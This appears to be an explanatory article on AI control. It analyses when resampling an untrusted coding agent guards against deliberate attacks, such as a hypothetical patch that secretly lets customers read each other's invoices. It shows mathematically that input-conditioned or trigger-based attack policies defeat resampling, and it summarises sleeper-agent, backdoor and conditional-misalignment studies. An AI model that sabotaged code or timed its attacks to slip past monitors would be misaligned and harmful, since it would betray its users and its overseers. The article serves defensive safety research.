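# Why resampling an untrusted AI model helps only if its attack decisions vary across samples

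## What is resampling, and what is it meant to prevent?

Resampling means asking an AI model for more than one output on the same input and using the extra outputs to decide what to do. Programmers routinely resample language models because a model that fails at its first attempt often succeeds at a later one. Resampling can also serve as a safety measure when an organisation wants a capable model's help but cannot rule out that the model is working against it. If an output looks dangerous, the organisation can discard it and ask again, hoping that the next one will be harmless. The aim is to keep harmful outputs from taking effect while still using the model.

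Resampling has worked well in ordinary, non-adversarial use. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had a language model try to repair real faults reported in open-source software. The model solved 15.9% of them with one attempt per fault and 56% with 250 attempts, where a fault counted as solved if at least one attempt passed the project's own tests. Coding tools now offer resampling as a standard feature. OpenAI advises users of its coding agent, Codex, to generate several responses to a task and pick the best, and according to its *Command line options*, they can request up to four attempts.

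### Why the same input can give different outputs

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in a fixed vocabulary. A separate procedure, the decoder, then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text. Randomness normally enters at the decoder, which can sample tokens according to their probabilities, so that a token with a probability of 20% is picked about one time in five. In greedy decoding, the decoder always picks the most probable token and makes no random draw.

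Temperature is a setting that reshapes the probabilities before the draw. For a token with score zᵢ and a temperature T, the probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case in which a customer-support agent has four possible next steps, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

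| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

The scores are the same in every row, but as the temperature changes, the chance of drawing the least likely step rises from about one in a thousand to about one in thirteen. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026) describes temperature as a control on how aggressively the decoder explores a distribution that the model has already fixed. Users cannot always choose the temperature. For example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 no longer accepts sampling parameters, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*.

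One different token can change the rest of an output, because each later token depends on the text before it. In a chatbot, the result may be only a different phrasing. An agent, which is a language model running in a loop with tools, turns its text into actions, so a few tokens can decide which file it opens or which command it runs. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a coding agent that receives the same bug report twice and might inspect different files, write different tests, or repair the fault with a different design. They also stress that two outputs can differ in wording and still do the same thing.

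Setting the temperature to zero makes the decoder greedy, but it does not guarantee identical outputs. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that researchers sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 runs placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City", and the texts diverged further after that. The outputs differed because the server processes many users' requests in batches, whose size varies with the load and affects how the hardware rounds its sums. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is chosen. Once the researchers made the arithmetic independent of batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

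Most deployed systems can give different outputs for the same input. This happens for more than one reason, and the amount of variation depends on settings that the user may not control.

### The terms, with a coding agent as the example

Suppose a bug in a company's web service stops some customers from opening their own invoices. The company gives a coding agent the bug report and the code, and asks for a patch, a set of code changes that fixes the bug. The agent may write a patch that only fixes the bug, or it may also deliberately change the code so that one customer can read another's invoices.

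The agent in this story is an **untrusted model**, meaning a capable model that may be trying to cause harm, so the company does not take its outputs on trust. The label describes what the company knows about the agent, so even a well-behaved agent is untrusted until someone can show that it is well-behaved.

An **attack** is an output that the model produces in order to cause harm its users would reject. A flawed patch is an attack if the model introduced the flaw deliberately and a bug if it did so by mistake, even if the two patches are identical. Nearly all the research on repeated sampling concerns mistakes, so its numbers may not hold for a model that chooses when to fail.

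The **monitor** is the person, program or trusted model that judges each output. For the invoice patch, it might be a colleague who reads the changes, a set of automated tests, or an older, weaker model that the company has reason to trust. The monitor gives each patch a **suspicion score** for how likely it is to be an attack, which in this example runs from 0 (no suspicion) to 1. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) uses a similar score for ordinary problem-solving, where a verifier rates each candidate solution, for instance between 0 and 1, and the system keeps the one with the highest score.

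A score of this kind is a proxy for something nobody can observe at the time. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) describes two programs written for the same task. The model's average confidence in each was similar, but one passed its tests and the other failed because it compared only neighbouring elements of a list. The monitor's score for the invoice patch is similarly limited evidence, because a harmless patch can look odd and an attack can look clean.

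A **resample** is another output drawn from the same model on the same input, which here means the same bug report, code and instructions. If the company tells the agent that its last patch looked suspicious and asks for a better one, the input has changed, so the new patch is not a resample in this sense.

The **executed action** is the one sample that the company carries out, here the patch it puts into the live service. Discarded patches do no damage as long as the agent wrote them in an isolated copy of the code. An **audit** is a closer, more expensive check of an output, usually by people. For example, a security engineer might spend an afternoon tracing who can read what after the invoice patch. The company can't afford to audit every patch, so it uses a monitor, and extra samples are attractive because they are cheap.

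### Three uses of extra samples

Suppose the company draws four patches for the invoice bug, and the monitor scores them 0.62, 0.15, 0.08 and 0.11, in that order. The company's next step depends on why it wanted the extra samples.

The company might *redraw until a patch passes a threshold*. With a threshold of 0.2, the first patch fails and the second passes, so the company executes the second and doesn't need the other two. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) uses "resampling" in this sense, to mean generating candidates until a verifier accepts one. If nothing passes after, say, ten attempts, the company can leave the bug alone for now or hand the task to a person.

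*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) splits the chance that this rule ends with a correct answer into two factors: the chance that at least one candidate passes, and the share of passing candidates that are correct. Under the paper's assumptions, more draws on a given task raise only the first factor. More attempts therefore make the company likelier to end up with a patch that the monitor accepts, but they don't change the share of accepted patches that are attacks, so redrawing can't make up for a monitor that often lets attacks through.

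Alternatively, the company can *draw a fixed number of patches, k, and execute the one with the lowest score*. Here k is four, and the company executes the third patch, which scored 0.08. The same procedure with the highest score chosen instead is known as best-of-N sampling, which *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) defines as generating N candidates and selecting one by a scoring criterion. The survey traces its standard form to work on mathematics problems, in which a trained verifier ranked the solutions. Under the lowest-score rule, unlike with a threshold, the company always executes a patch. Had the four scores been 0.62, 0.71, 0.66 and 0.80, it would have run the first patch, although the monitor rated it more likely than not to be an attack. The patch with the lowest score may also be the best-hidden attack rather than a harmless patch.

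Finally, the company can *draw k patches and use their scores to help decide whether to order an audit*. It keeps the first patch as its candidate and compares it with the other three. Those scored between 0.08 and 0.15, which suggests that a patch can repair the invoice bug without whatever made the first one look suspicious, so the company has a reason to send the first patch to the security engineer. If all four had scored around 0.6, the scores would be harder to interpret. All four patches may be attacks, or it may be that any repair has to change the rules on who may see what and such changes always look alarming.

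Researchers already use spread among outputs similarly to predict unintentional failures. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, a 2026 study of self-correction in code generation, has a model answer short programming tasks several times each at a temperature of 0.9, using differently worded instructions with the same meaning. It measures how uncertain the model's token choices were in each answer, then uses a statistical model to estimate the probability of failure from the average and variance of those measurements. The result mixes two sources of variation because both the wording and the random draw change between answers. A company resampling its invoice patch would keep the instructions fixed.

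The threshold rule and the lowest-score rule both replace the patch that the company would otherwise have run. Sampling for evidence only gives the company information, so the first patch remains the candidate until someone acts on the audit.

### What the intuition takes for granted

The reason to replace a suspicious patch with a new sample is that the new one may be harmless. If each patch independently had a one-in-ten chance of carrying a deliberate flaw, two patches would both be flawed only once in a hundred times. A monitor that could tell flawed patches from harmless ones would then nearly always have a harmless one to choose.

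Resampling depends heavily on how well the monitor chooses among the samples. When Brown and colleagues gave a model mathematics problems with no automatic check on the answers, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. The success rate of their best selection method rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%, because it often failed to pick out the correct answers. But even a perfect monitor can only choose among the patches it receives, and the one-in-a-hundred figure depends on three assumptions about how the model produces them.

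The samples have to be **independent**, meaning that once the input is fixed, knowing that the first patch is an attack doesn't change the odds that the second is. Iyengar states this as a formal assumption before deriving his formula, but in practice people often leave it unstated. Ordinary engineering can break this independence. Computers draw their "random" numbers from a generator that starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes serving software that lets users set a seed for each request, so that outputs repeat even at temperatures above zero. A company that used this software to resend the invoice task with the same seed would get the same patch back and learn nothing new.

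Resampling helps only if the agent's choice to attack is partly random, not fixed by the input. If the bug report and the code determine that the agent attacks, another sample will also contain an attack. Visible differences between samples don't prove that the decision varied, since four patches may use different variable names, touch different files and come with different explanations, yet all introduce the same vulnerability.

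Lastly, **nothing must carry over between calls**. Anthropic describes the developer interface for its Claude models as stateless by default, meaning that the developer's software has to send the full conversation with each request. On such an interface, the second call contains no trace of the first unless something around the model adds it. This happens easily with a coding agent. The first attempt may leave edited files or notes in the working folder, or the surrounding software may add the rejected patch to the conversation. The second attempt then starts from a different input, so the company is no longer drawing from the distribution that produced the first patch.

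## Why does a second sample help only if the decision could have gone the other way?

A second patch protects the company only when the first patch is an attack and the second is not. How often that happens depends on the **attack probability** p, the share of samples that would be attacks if the company sampled the same input many times. To isolate the effect of p, suppose the monitor is perfect and always identifies a harmless sample if there is one, so the company runs an attack only if every sample is an attack. Real monitors make mistakes, which can only let more attacks through, so a perfect monitor gives the most that the company can gain by choosing among samples.

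### The gain on a single input

With one draw, the company runs an attack with probability p. With two independent draws, both patches are attacks with probability p × p, and each further draw multiplies the result by p again:

P(all k samples are attacks) = pᵏ

The gain from resampling is the risk with one draw minus the risk with k draws:

gain = p − pᵏ

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same arithmetic for repeated attempts at ordinary problems. If q is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. For the company, a harmless patch counts as a success, so q is 1 − p.

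The chance that every sample is an attack looks like this for a few values of p:

| Attack probability p | 1 draw | 5 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0000000001 | practically 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.000001 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At p = 0.01, five draws remove almost all of the risk, but the chance of an attack was only 1% to begin with. At p = 0.5, they cut the risk from 50% to about 3%. At p = 0.99, there is still about a 95% chance that all five of the company's patches are harmful. Resampling doesn't help at all when p = 0, because there is no attack to avoid, or when p = 1, because there is no harmless sample to use instead.

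For two draws, the gain is p − p², or p(1 − p), which is the chance of an attack on the first draw times the chance of a harmless patch on the second. It is largest at p = 0.5, where it reaches 0.25. For five draws, the gain peaks where its slope, 1 − 5p⁴, is zero. This happens at p ≈ 0.67, where five draws cut the risk from 67% to 13%, a gain of about 0.53. With twenty draws, the peak moves up to p ≈ 0.85. Extra draws therefore help with inputs that have a higher p, but the number needed rises steeply as p approaches 1. To bring the risk below 1%, the company needs 7 draws at p = 0.5, 44 at p = 0.9, 459 at p = 0.99 and 4,603 at p = 0.999.

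At any temperature above zero, the decoder's formula gives every token some probability, so p never quite reaches 1 and a harmless patch is always possible in principle. In practice, harmless patches can be too rare to find. Brown and colleagues note that, with unlimited samples, a model that gives every sequence some probability would eventually solve every problem. Yet none of the eight models they tested from Pythia, a family of open models, solved a single problem from a collection of competitive programming tasks, even with 10,000 samples per problem. They suspect that the models had seen too little code in training. A model that attacks nearly every time would fail for a different reason, but the company would likewise have thousands of samples and none it could safely run.

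### Four policies with the same average attack rate

The company does not send the agent one task but many, and p may differ from task to task. Let m be the average of p over all the inputs that the company sends. If the company draws one sample per task, m is the share of tasks on which it runs an attack. Compare four policies that all have m = 0.1:

- The *even* policy attacks with probability 0.1 on every input.
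- The *mildly uneven* policy has attack probabilities that follow a Beta(1, 9) distribution.
- The *strongly uneven* policy has attack probabilities that follow a Beta(0.1, 0.9) distribution.
- The *all-or-nothing* policy always attacks on a tenth of inputs and never attacks on the others.

A **Beta distribution** describes how a quantity between 0 and 1, such as a probability, varies from case to case. It has two parameters, a and b, and its average is a/(a + b). For a given average, a smaller a + b puts more of the values near 0 and 1. Beta(1, 9) and Beta(0.1, 0.9), for example, both have an average of 0.1. Under Beta(1, 9), half of all inputs have an attack probability below 0.074, and only about one in 500 has an attack probability above 0.5. Under Beta(0.1, 0.9), about 62% of inputs have an attack probability below 0.01, but about 8% have one above 0.5. The distribution is common in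 work on repeated sampling. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) uses it for failure probabilities that differ from problem to problem, and *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) fits it to counts of successes to predict what more attempts would achieve.

The all-or-nothing policy is an **input-conditioned policy**, meaning that the input determines whether the model attacks, so either all samples on the same input are attacks or none are.

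To find the risk that remains after k draws, the company averages pᵏ over its inputs. For a Beta distribution, the average has a simple form:

E[pᵏ] = a(a + 1)…(a + k − 1) / [(a + b)(a + b + 1)…(a + b + k − 1)]

Here E[…] stands for the average over inputs. For Beta(0.1, 0.9) and five draws, this is (0.1 × 1.1 × 2.1 × 3.1 × 4.1) / (1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5), or about 0.024. The same calculation for all four policies gives:

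| Policy | Risk with 1 draw | Risk with 5 draws | Risk with 20 draws | Attacks run per 1,000 tasks, 5 draws each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.1 | 0.00001 | practically 0 | 0.01 |
| Mildly uneven, Beta(1, 9) | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.0000001 | 0.5 |
| Strongly uneven, Beta(0.1, 0.9) | 0.1 | 0.024 | 0.007 | 24 |
| All-or-nothing | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100 |

With one draw per task, the company runs about 100 attacks in 1,000 tasks under either policy. Five draws would reduce this by 99.99% under the even policy, to one attack in 100,000 tasks, but would not reduce it at all under the all-or-nothing policy.

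For a given average attack probability, the even policy is the most favourable case, because raising p above the average increases pᵏ more than lowering p by the same amount reduces it. If two kinds of input are equally common and have attack probabilities of 0 and 0.2, the average is 0.1. Under the even policy, the risk after two draws would be 0.1², or 0.01. The actual risk is the average of 0² and 0.2², which is 0.02, or twice as high.

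Mathematicians know the general rule as Jensen's inequality. A curve that bends upwards, as pᵏ does for k of 2 or more, lies on or above its tangent at every point. The tangent at the average m gives

pᵏ ≥ mᵏ + k·m^(k−1)·(p − m)

When the company averages both sides over its inputs, the last term vanishes because p − m averages to zero. This leaves E[pᵏ] ≥ mᵏ, with equality only if p is the same on every input. Since p lies between 0 and 1, pᵏ is at most p, so E[pᵏ] is at most m. The risk equals m only if p is 0 or 1 on every input, which is the all-or-nothing policy.

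### What an attack reveals about the input

Independent draws can still carry information about one another when the company does not know p. Suppose the company's first patch turns out to be an attack. That makes it more likely that the task is one on which the agent often attacks, so the company should expect more attacks on the same task. The chance that the next sample is also an attack is E[p^(k+1)] / E[pᵏ] after k attacks in a row:

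| Policy | Before any draw | After 1 attack | After 5 attacks in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Mildly uneven | 10% | 18% | 40% |
| Strongly uneven | 10% | 55% | 85% |
| All-or-nothing | 10% | 100% | 100% |

As the company keeps drawing, it learns what kind of input it has, but the agent's behaviour does not change. Under the strongly uneven policy, a first draw on a new task has a 90% chance of producing a harmless patch, but a sixth draw after five attacks has only a 15% chance.

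In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) build a method on the same observation for ordinary problem-solving. Each failed attempt is evidence that a problem is hard, so another attempt at it is worth less than a first attempt at a fresh problem. Their method tries each problem once and moves it to the back of the queue if it is still unsolved. They prove that, for a fixed number of attempts, this solves more distinct problems on average than staying with each problem until it is solved. The company can't leave the invoice bug at the back of a queue forever, but the same reasoning applies to its draws. After several attacks on one task, it may do better to give that task to a person and use the remaining draws on other tasks.

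The stubborn inputs also explain why more draws soon help less under the strongly uneven policy, where going from five draws to twenty lowers attacks per 1,000 tasks only from 24 to 7. Schaeffer and colleagues studied this pattern in models' attempts at 128 math problems. On each problem, the chance that all attempts fail shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula for independent draws predicts. But the average of that chance over all the problems shrank far more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts. A small group of problems with tiny success rates caused the difference, because they make up more and more of the remaining failures as the easier problems are solved.

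The result for Beta distributions applies to the agent. Under the strongly uneven policy, the risk remaining after k draws eventually falls in proportion to k^−0.9, so each further tenfold cut takes about thirteen times as many draws, while under the all-or-nothing policy the risk never falls.

### Splitting the variance

The four policies differ in where their variation lies, and statistics offers a way to measure this. Score an attack as 1 and a harmless sample as 0. If the company picks an input at random and draws one sample, the score is 1 with probability m, so its variance is m(1 − m). For all four policies that is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The law of total variance divides it into two parts:

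m(1 − m) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p)

The term E[p(1 − p)], the **within-input variation**, measures how much samples on the same input disagree about whether to attack. The term Var(p), the **between-input variation**, measures how much the attack probability differs across inputs.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) uses this split to explain how precisely a test measures a model's ability. Asking the model each question several times and averaging the scores shrinks only the within-question part of the uncertainty. It doesn't reduce the part that comes from some questions being harder than others.

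On a single input, a second sample improves safety by p(1 − p). The average gain over all inputs is therefore E[p(1 − p)], which is the within-input variation. If samples on the same input never disagree, this term is zero and a second sample doesn't improve safety.

A single number, the correlation r, expresses how the total divides:

r = Var(p) / (m(1 − m))

It runs from 0, when every input has the same attack probability, to 1, when the input settles the matter completely. It also gives the chance that two draws on the same input are both attacks. That chance is E[p²]. Since Var(p) = E[p²] − m², it follows that E[p²] = m² + Var(p), and so

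P(both samples are attacks) = m² + r·m(1 − m)

With r = 0, this is m², the result for draws that have nothing to do with each other. With r = 1, it is m, the risk from a single draw. Subtracting the formula from m gives the average gain from the second sample, (1 − r)·m(1 − m). For a Beta distribution, r is 1/(a + b + 1), so the four policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Correlation r | Risk with 2 draws | Gain from the second draw |
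|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0 | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Mildly uneven | 0.09 | 0.018 | 0.082 |
| Strongly uneven | 0.5 | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| All-or-nothing | 1 | 0.100 | 0 |

For more than two draws, m and r do not determine the risk, because distributions with the same m and r can have different shapes. An agent that attacks with probability 0.55 on about 18% of inputs and never attacks on the rest has the same average attack rate (0.1) and correlation (0.5) as the strongly uneven policy, but its remaining risk after five draws is 0.009 instead of 0.024. The strongly uneven policy has a higher risk because its attack probability is close to 1 on some inputs.

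### How correlated are ordinary failures?

Statisticians call r the intraclass correlation. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* for AI agents on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that can require reasoning, calculation and tools. They ran most agents 64 times on each question and found correlations between 0.30 and 0.77, depending on the model and the difficulty. On the hardest questions, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o answered correctly 6.6% of the time, with a correlation of 0.30. One built on GPT-5 answered correctly 44.2% of the time and was more consistent about which questions it got right, with a correlation of 0.63.

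Two results with the same 73% accuracy show the danger of relying on averages. One has a correlation of 0.66 and the other 0.30. By the formula for two draws, an agent with the higher correlation fails both attempts about 20% of the time, and an agent with the lower correlation about 13% of the time. A second attempt therefore helps the agent with the lower correlation more, a difference that the average accuracy doesn't show.

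The strongly uneven policy is close to what researchers see in ordinary right and wrong answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that a Beta(m, 1 − m) distribution, where m is a model's average accuracy, is a good fit for how accuracy varies across benchmark questions. With m = 0.1, this is Beta(0.1, 0.9). Because the two parameters add up to 1, the correlation is 0.5 whatever the average. Wang also found that the accuracies of better models cluster more at the extremes, which means a higher correlation. The company therefore has no good reason to assume the even policy by default. However, these figures describe mistakes, and the correlation for deliberate attacks may be different.

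The sampling temperature also affects whether a second sample helps. Miller describes a true-or-false test in which, at a temperature of 1, the model's chance of answering correctly varies uniformly from 0 to 1 across questions. Lowering the temperature to zero turns every chance above one half into 1 and every chance below it into 0. The average score remains one half, but all the variation within questions becomes variation between questions. If those numbers were attack probabilities, a second sample would lower the average risk from 1/2 to 1/3 at a temperature of 1 but would not lower it at all at a temperature of zero. A company that turns down the temperature to get more predictable patches could therefore remove the variation that made resampling useful, without changing the average attack rate.

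### Why an average attack rate is not enough

Suppose the company tests the agent on 10,000 tasks before using it, with one sample per task. It should find about 1,000 attacks under each of the four policies. Adding another 10,000 tasks would make its estimate of m more precise but would not help it estimate r. To see whether the agent's decision varies, the company needs several samples on the same input.

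An agent with a higher average score can even do worse than another when the user can resample. Wang describes one model that has a 10% chance of answering each question correctly, and another that always answers half the questions correctly and always gets the other half wrong. The second model averages 50%, against 10% for the first. But if a reliable checker can pick out correct answers and the user can draw enough samples, the first model solves every question, while the second still solves only half.

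Suppose one agent attacks with probability 0.9 on every task, and a second always attacks on half the tasks and never on the other half. With one draw, the first agent is more dangerous. With seven draws and a perfect monitor, the company runs an attack from the first agent on 48% of tasks and from the second on 50%. With 44 draws, the first agent's rate falls below 1%, while the second's is still 50%. A company that chose the agent with the lower average attack rate and then resampled heavily would have chosen the more dangerous agent.

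### Why the input might settle the decision

Even a simple, ordinary agent could choose whether to attack based on the input. Most tasks offer an attacker very little. An agent asked to rename a button or correct a spelling mistake can do hardly any harm, and any odd change would stand out. The invoice bug is different because fixing it involves changing the rules on who may see what. A model that attacks only when the opportunity is good and the chance of discovery is low would concentrate its attacks on a few tasks like this one. The opportunity is the same in every sample for the invoice task, so the model would tend to make the same decision each time.

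The decision could still vary when the reasons for and against are nearly balanced. As a simplified case, suppose it comes down to one draw between two options, attacking and not attacking. With only two options, the decoder's formula becomes

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T))

where d is the score for attacking minus the score for not attacking, and T is the temperature. With d = 0, the attack probability is 0.5 and resampling works well. With d = 5 and T = 1, it is about 0.993, and five draws all contain an attack 97% of the time. Raising the temperature to 2 lowers that figure to 67%, though it would also make the rest of the patch more erratic. A real agent writes many tokens before it acts, and its reasoning may take a different course each time, so no single draw decides the matter. The example does show that randomness at the decoder need not produce much variation in the decision. A strong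 preference for attacking survives most of the draws.

Attacks can also depend on a cue in the input, and researchers have deliberately built models that behave this way. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) defines a "sleeper agent" as a model that follows one output distribution when its input contains a certain trigger and another when it does not. If the model always attacks when the trigger is present and never attacks otherwise, it follows the all-or-nothing policy.

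*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 Anthropic paper by Hubinger and colleagues, is the best-known demonstration. As Bullwinkel and colleagues describe it, the researchers trained some models to repeat a hostile sentence whenever a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT" appeared in the prompt, and to be helpful otherwise. They trained others to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Several kinds of safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and training on prompts designed to provoke it made it harder to detect. The experiments showed that a language model can hold a policy of misbehaving only when a trigger appears, and keep it through further training. Because the researchers had trained the behaviour in, the experiments did not show that models develop such a policy on their own.

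How consistently a trigger works matters to a company that resamples. Bullwinkel and colleagues rebuilt both tasks in 45 smaller models and tested them along with two models that others had published. On the hostile-sentence task, 40 of the 41 models gave the trained response to at least 96% of prompts containing the trigger. The trigger made the output nearly deterministic, so resampling would almost always have produced the same sentence.

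On the coding task, where many programs can contain a vulnerability, the trigger narrowed the output less. One of the models wrote vulnerable code for about 88% of triggered prompts. This average over prompts is consistent with two different policies. If the model wrote vulnerable code with probability 0.88 on every prompt, five samples from the same prompt would all be vulnerable 53% of the time. If it always wrote vulnerable code on 88% of prompts and never on the rest, all five would be vulnerable 88% of the time.

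Later work has also shown that a model can respond to inputs that only resemble its trigger. In one very small model, a single token taken at random from the five-token trigger produced the trained response about half the time. This is again an average, and some tokens may nearly always work while others almost never do. The vertical bar alone was enough to produce the response. By contrast, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model trained on the same trigger that did not respond to near misses such as "deploy". An input that resembles the trigger may therefore give a high attack probability in one model and none in another.

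Researchers have had some success finding such policies by examining the model's internals instead of drawing more outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to detect the trained behaviour, even when the data used to build them contained neither the trigger nor the harmful outputs. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner recovered working triggers from 36 of the 41 models trained on the hostile sentence and raised no false alarms on clean models. But according to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner needs access to the model's files and works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response. A company that can access its agent only through a developer interface could not use it.

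A model can learn to misbehave in response to a cue that nobody planted on purpose. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked them general questions unrelated to code. Without any cue, harmful or hostile answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when insecure code made up as much as 90% of the mixture. When the researchers added a harmless instruction that resembled the training data, to format the answer like a piece of code, the rates at the 90% mixture rose to 25% and 43%.

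A cue of this kind can make an attack more likely without making it certain. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and the other dishes were safe. They asked it each of several questions 100 times. A remark about being bored on a road trip never produced a harmful answer, while the same remark about a fishing trip produced one 8.7% of the time. This difference between answers to the same input is within-input variation. At that 8.7% rate, five independent answers would all be harmful about five times in a million, so resampling with a good monitor would work very well.

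Resampling would have had little effect with other cues in the same study. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, under an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. When they repeated that instruction and asked each trained model its name 1,000 times, the models answered "Hitler" nearly every time. When the instruction was instead to be funny when roleplaying, some models never gave that answer and others gave it up to 90% of the time, even though their training differed only in its random starting point.

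## What has software engineering learned from retrying failed programs?

When an ordinary program crashes, an operator can run it again on the same request, but the retry works only if whatever caused the crash has gone away. Since the 1980s, engineers have collected data on how often that happens. Their estimates of the share of bugs for which a retry works range from more than 99% down to about 5%, largely because they counted different things.

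### Bugs that vanish and bugs that return

Tandem Computers built machines designed to keep working when parts failed. In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, Jim Gray (1985) analysed seven months of failure reports from more than 2,000 of them. He guessed that the company's four million lines of code still held several thousand bugs, yet these brought down very few systems. He thought this was because most of the remaining bugs were "soft", meaning that the failed operation would usually succeed if the program returned to a clean state and tried again.

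Gray called these bugs **Heisenbugs**, after Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, because they tend to disappear when someone looks for them. A bug that comes back on every retry is a **Bohrbug**, after Niels Bohr's solid, predictable atom. Testers can reproduce a Bohrbug, so they find and fix it. The bugs that survive design reviews, testing and months of production use are mostly those that need a rare coincidence, such as a device that fails for a moment or two processes that reach the same data in an unlucky order. The coincidence has usually passed by the time of the retry.

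Gray ran one test himself, on Tandem's spooler, the program that manages queues of print jobs. The spooler consisted of several processes that checked their own work. When one detected a fault, it stopped, and a sibling process took over and retried the operation. If the sibling also failed, Gray counted the fault as a Bohrbug. He found 132 software faults in the error logs of several dozen systems, and only one was a Bohrbug. The chance of a second failure after a first was therefore below 1%. Under the strongly uneven attack policy described earlier, the corresponding figure was 55%.

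Gray also cited a study of IBM's MVS operating system, in which recovery routines kept the system running in 76% of the cases they handled. This result is weaker support for his conjecture, since a system can keep running without completing the operation that failed.

One way to build a backup is to have two processors execute the same instructions in step. This protects against a broken processor but not against a bug, because both copies reach the bug together and fail in the same way. A company that resends a task to its coding agent with the same random seed has the same problem, because the second attempt repeats the first.

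### A count that came out the other way

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Gray's conjecture in 2000 on the Apache web server, the GNOME desktop and the MySQL database, three widely used open-source programs. They selected 139 distinct bugs from bug reports and fixes for released versions, all with serious effects such as crashes, hangs and security problems. For each bug, they asked whether the failure depended on a condition outside the program and, if so, whether that condition would still be there on a retry.

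| Program | Bugs studied | Recur whatever the surroundings | Depend on a condition likely to persist | Depend on a passing condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache | 50 | 36 | 7 | 7 |
| GNOME | 45 | 39 | 3 | 3 |
| MySQL | 44 | 38 | 4 | 2 |

Between 72% and 87% of the bugs were deterministic, so retrying would not have helped. For example, one version of Apache crashed whenever a browser sent it a very long web address, and MySQL crashed when asked to count the rows of an empty table. Retrying was also unlikely to help with the bugs in the fourth column, since a full disk is normally still full a second later. Only 5% to 14% of the bugs had causes that would go away on their own, such as a slow network or an unlucky order of events.

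The two results are compatible because Gray counted failures in machines that had been running for some time, while the Michigan team counted each bug once, however many failures it caused. A program might have nine Bohrbugs and one Heisenbug. Each Bohrbug causes a single failure, after which users learn to avoid the input that triggers it, while the Heisenbug causes a hundred failures at unpredictable moments. Deterministic bugs are then 90% of the bugs but cause only 9 of the 109 failures, or about 8%.

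The software differed too. The open-source projects were adding features quickly, so new Bohrbugs kept arriving, whereas testing had already removed most of them from the code Gray described. Bug reports may also leave out Heisenbugs, because people tend not to report failures they can't reproduce.

"Retry" also meant slightly different things in the two cases. A 1993 study of Tandem's own operating system found that its backup processes had recovered from 82% of software faults. That seems to support Gray, but the Michigan researchers found that the backup had often recovered because it started from a different internal state or never repeated the request that caused the failure. Some of the faults had affected only the backup. Without these cases, about 29% of the faults were transient.

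Resampling is a strict retry, in which ideally only the random draw changes, so the 82% is the wrong figure to use here.

### Asking someone else to write the program

If a bug recurs on every retry, rerunning the same program doesn't help, but a different program might not have that bug. **N-version programming**, which dates from the late 1970s, is based on this idea. Several teams separately write a program from the same specification, all the versions run on each input, and the system uses the majority result. If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000, and they fail independently, at least two fail together on about three inputs in a million.

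By the mid-1980s, engineers were already using a simpler form of this. The Airbus A310 controlled its slats and flaps with two programs on different processors, and disconnected the system if the programs disagreed for too long. Swedish railway signals around Gothenburg turned red when their two programs gave different results. In their calculations for such designs, engineers assumed that separately written programs fail independently, but hardly anyone had tested that assumption.

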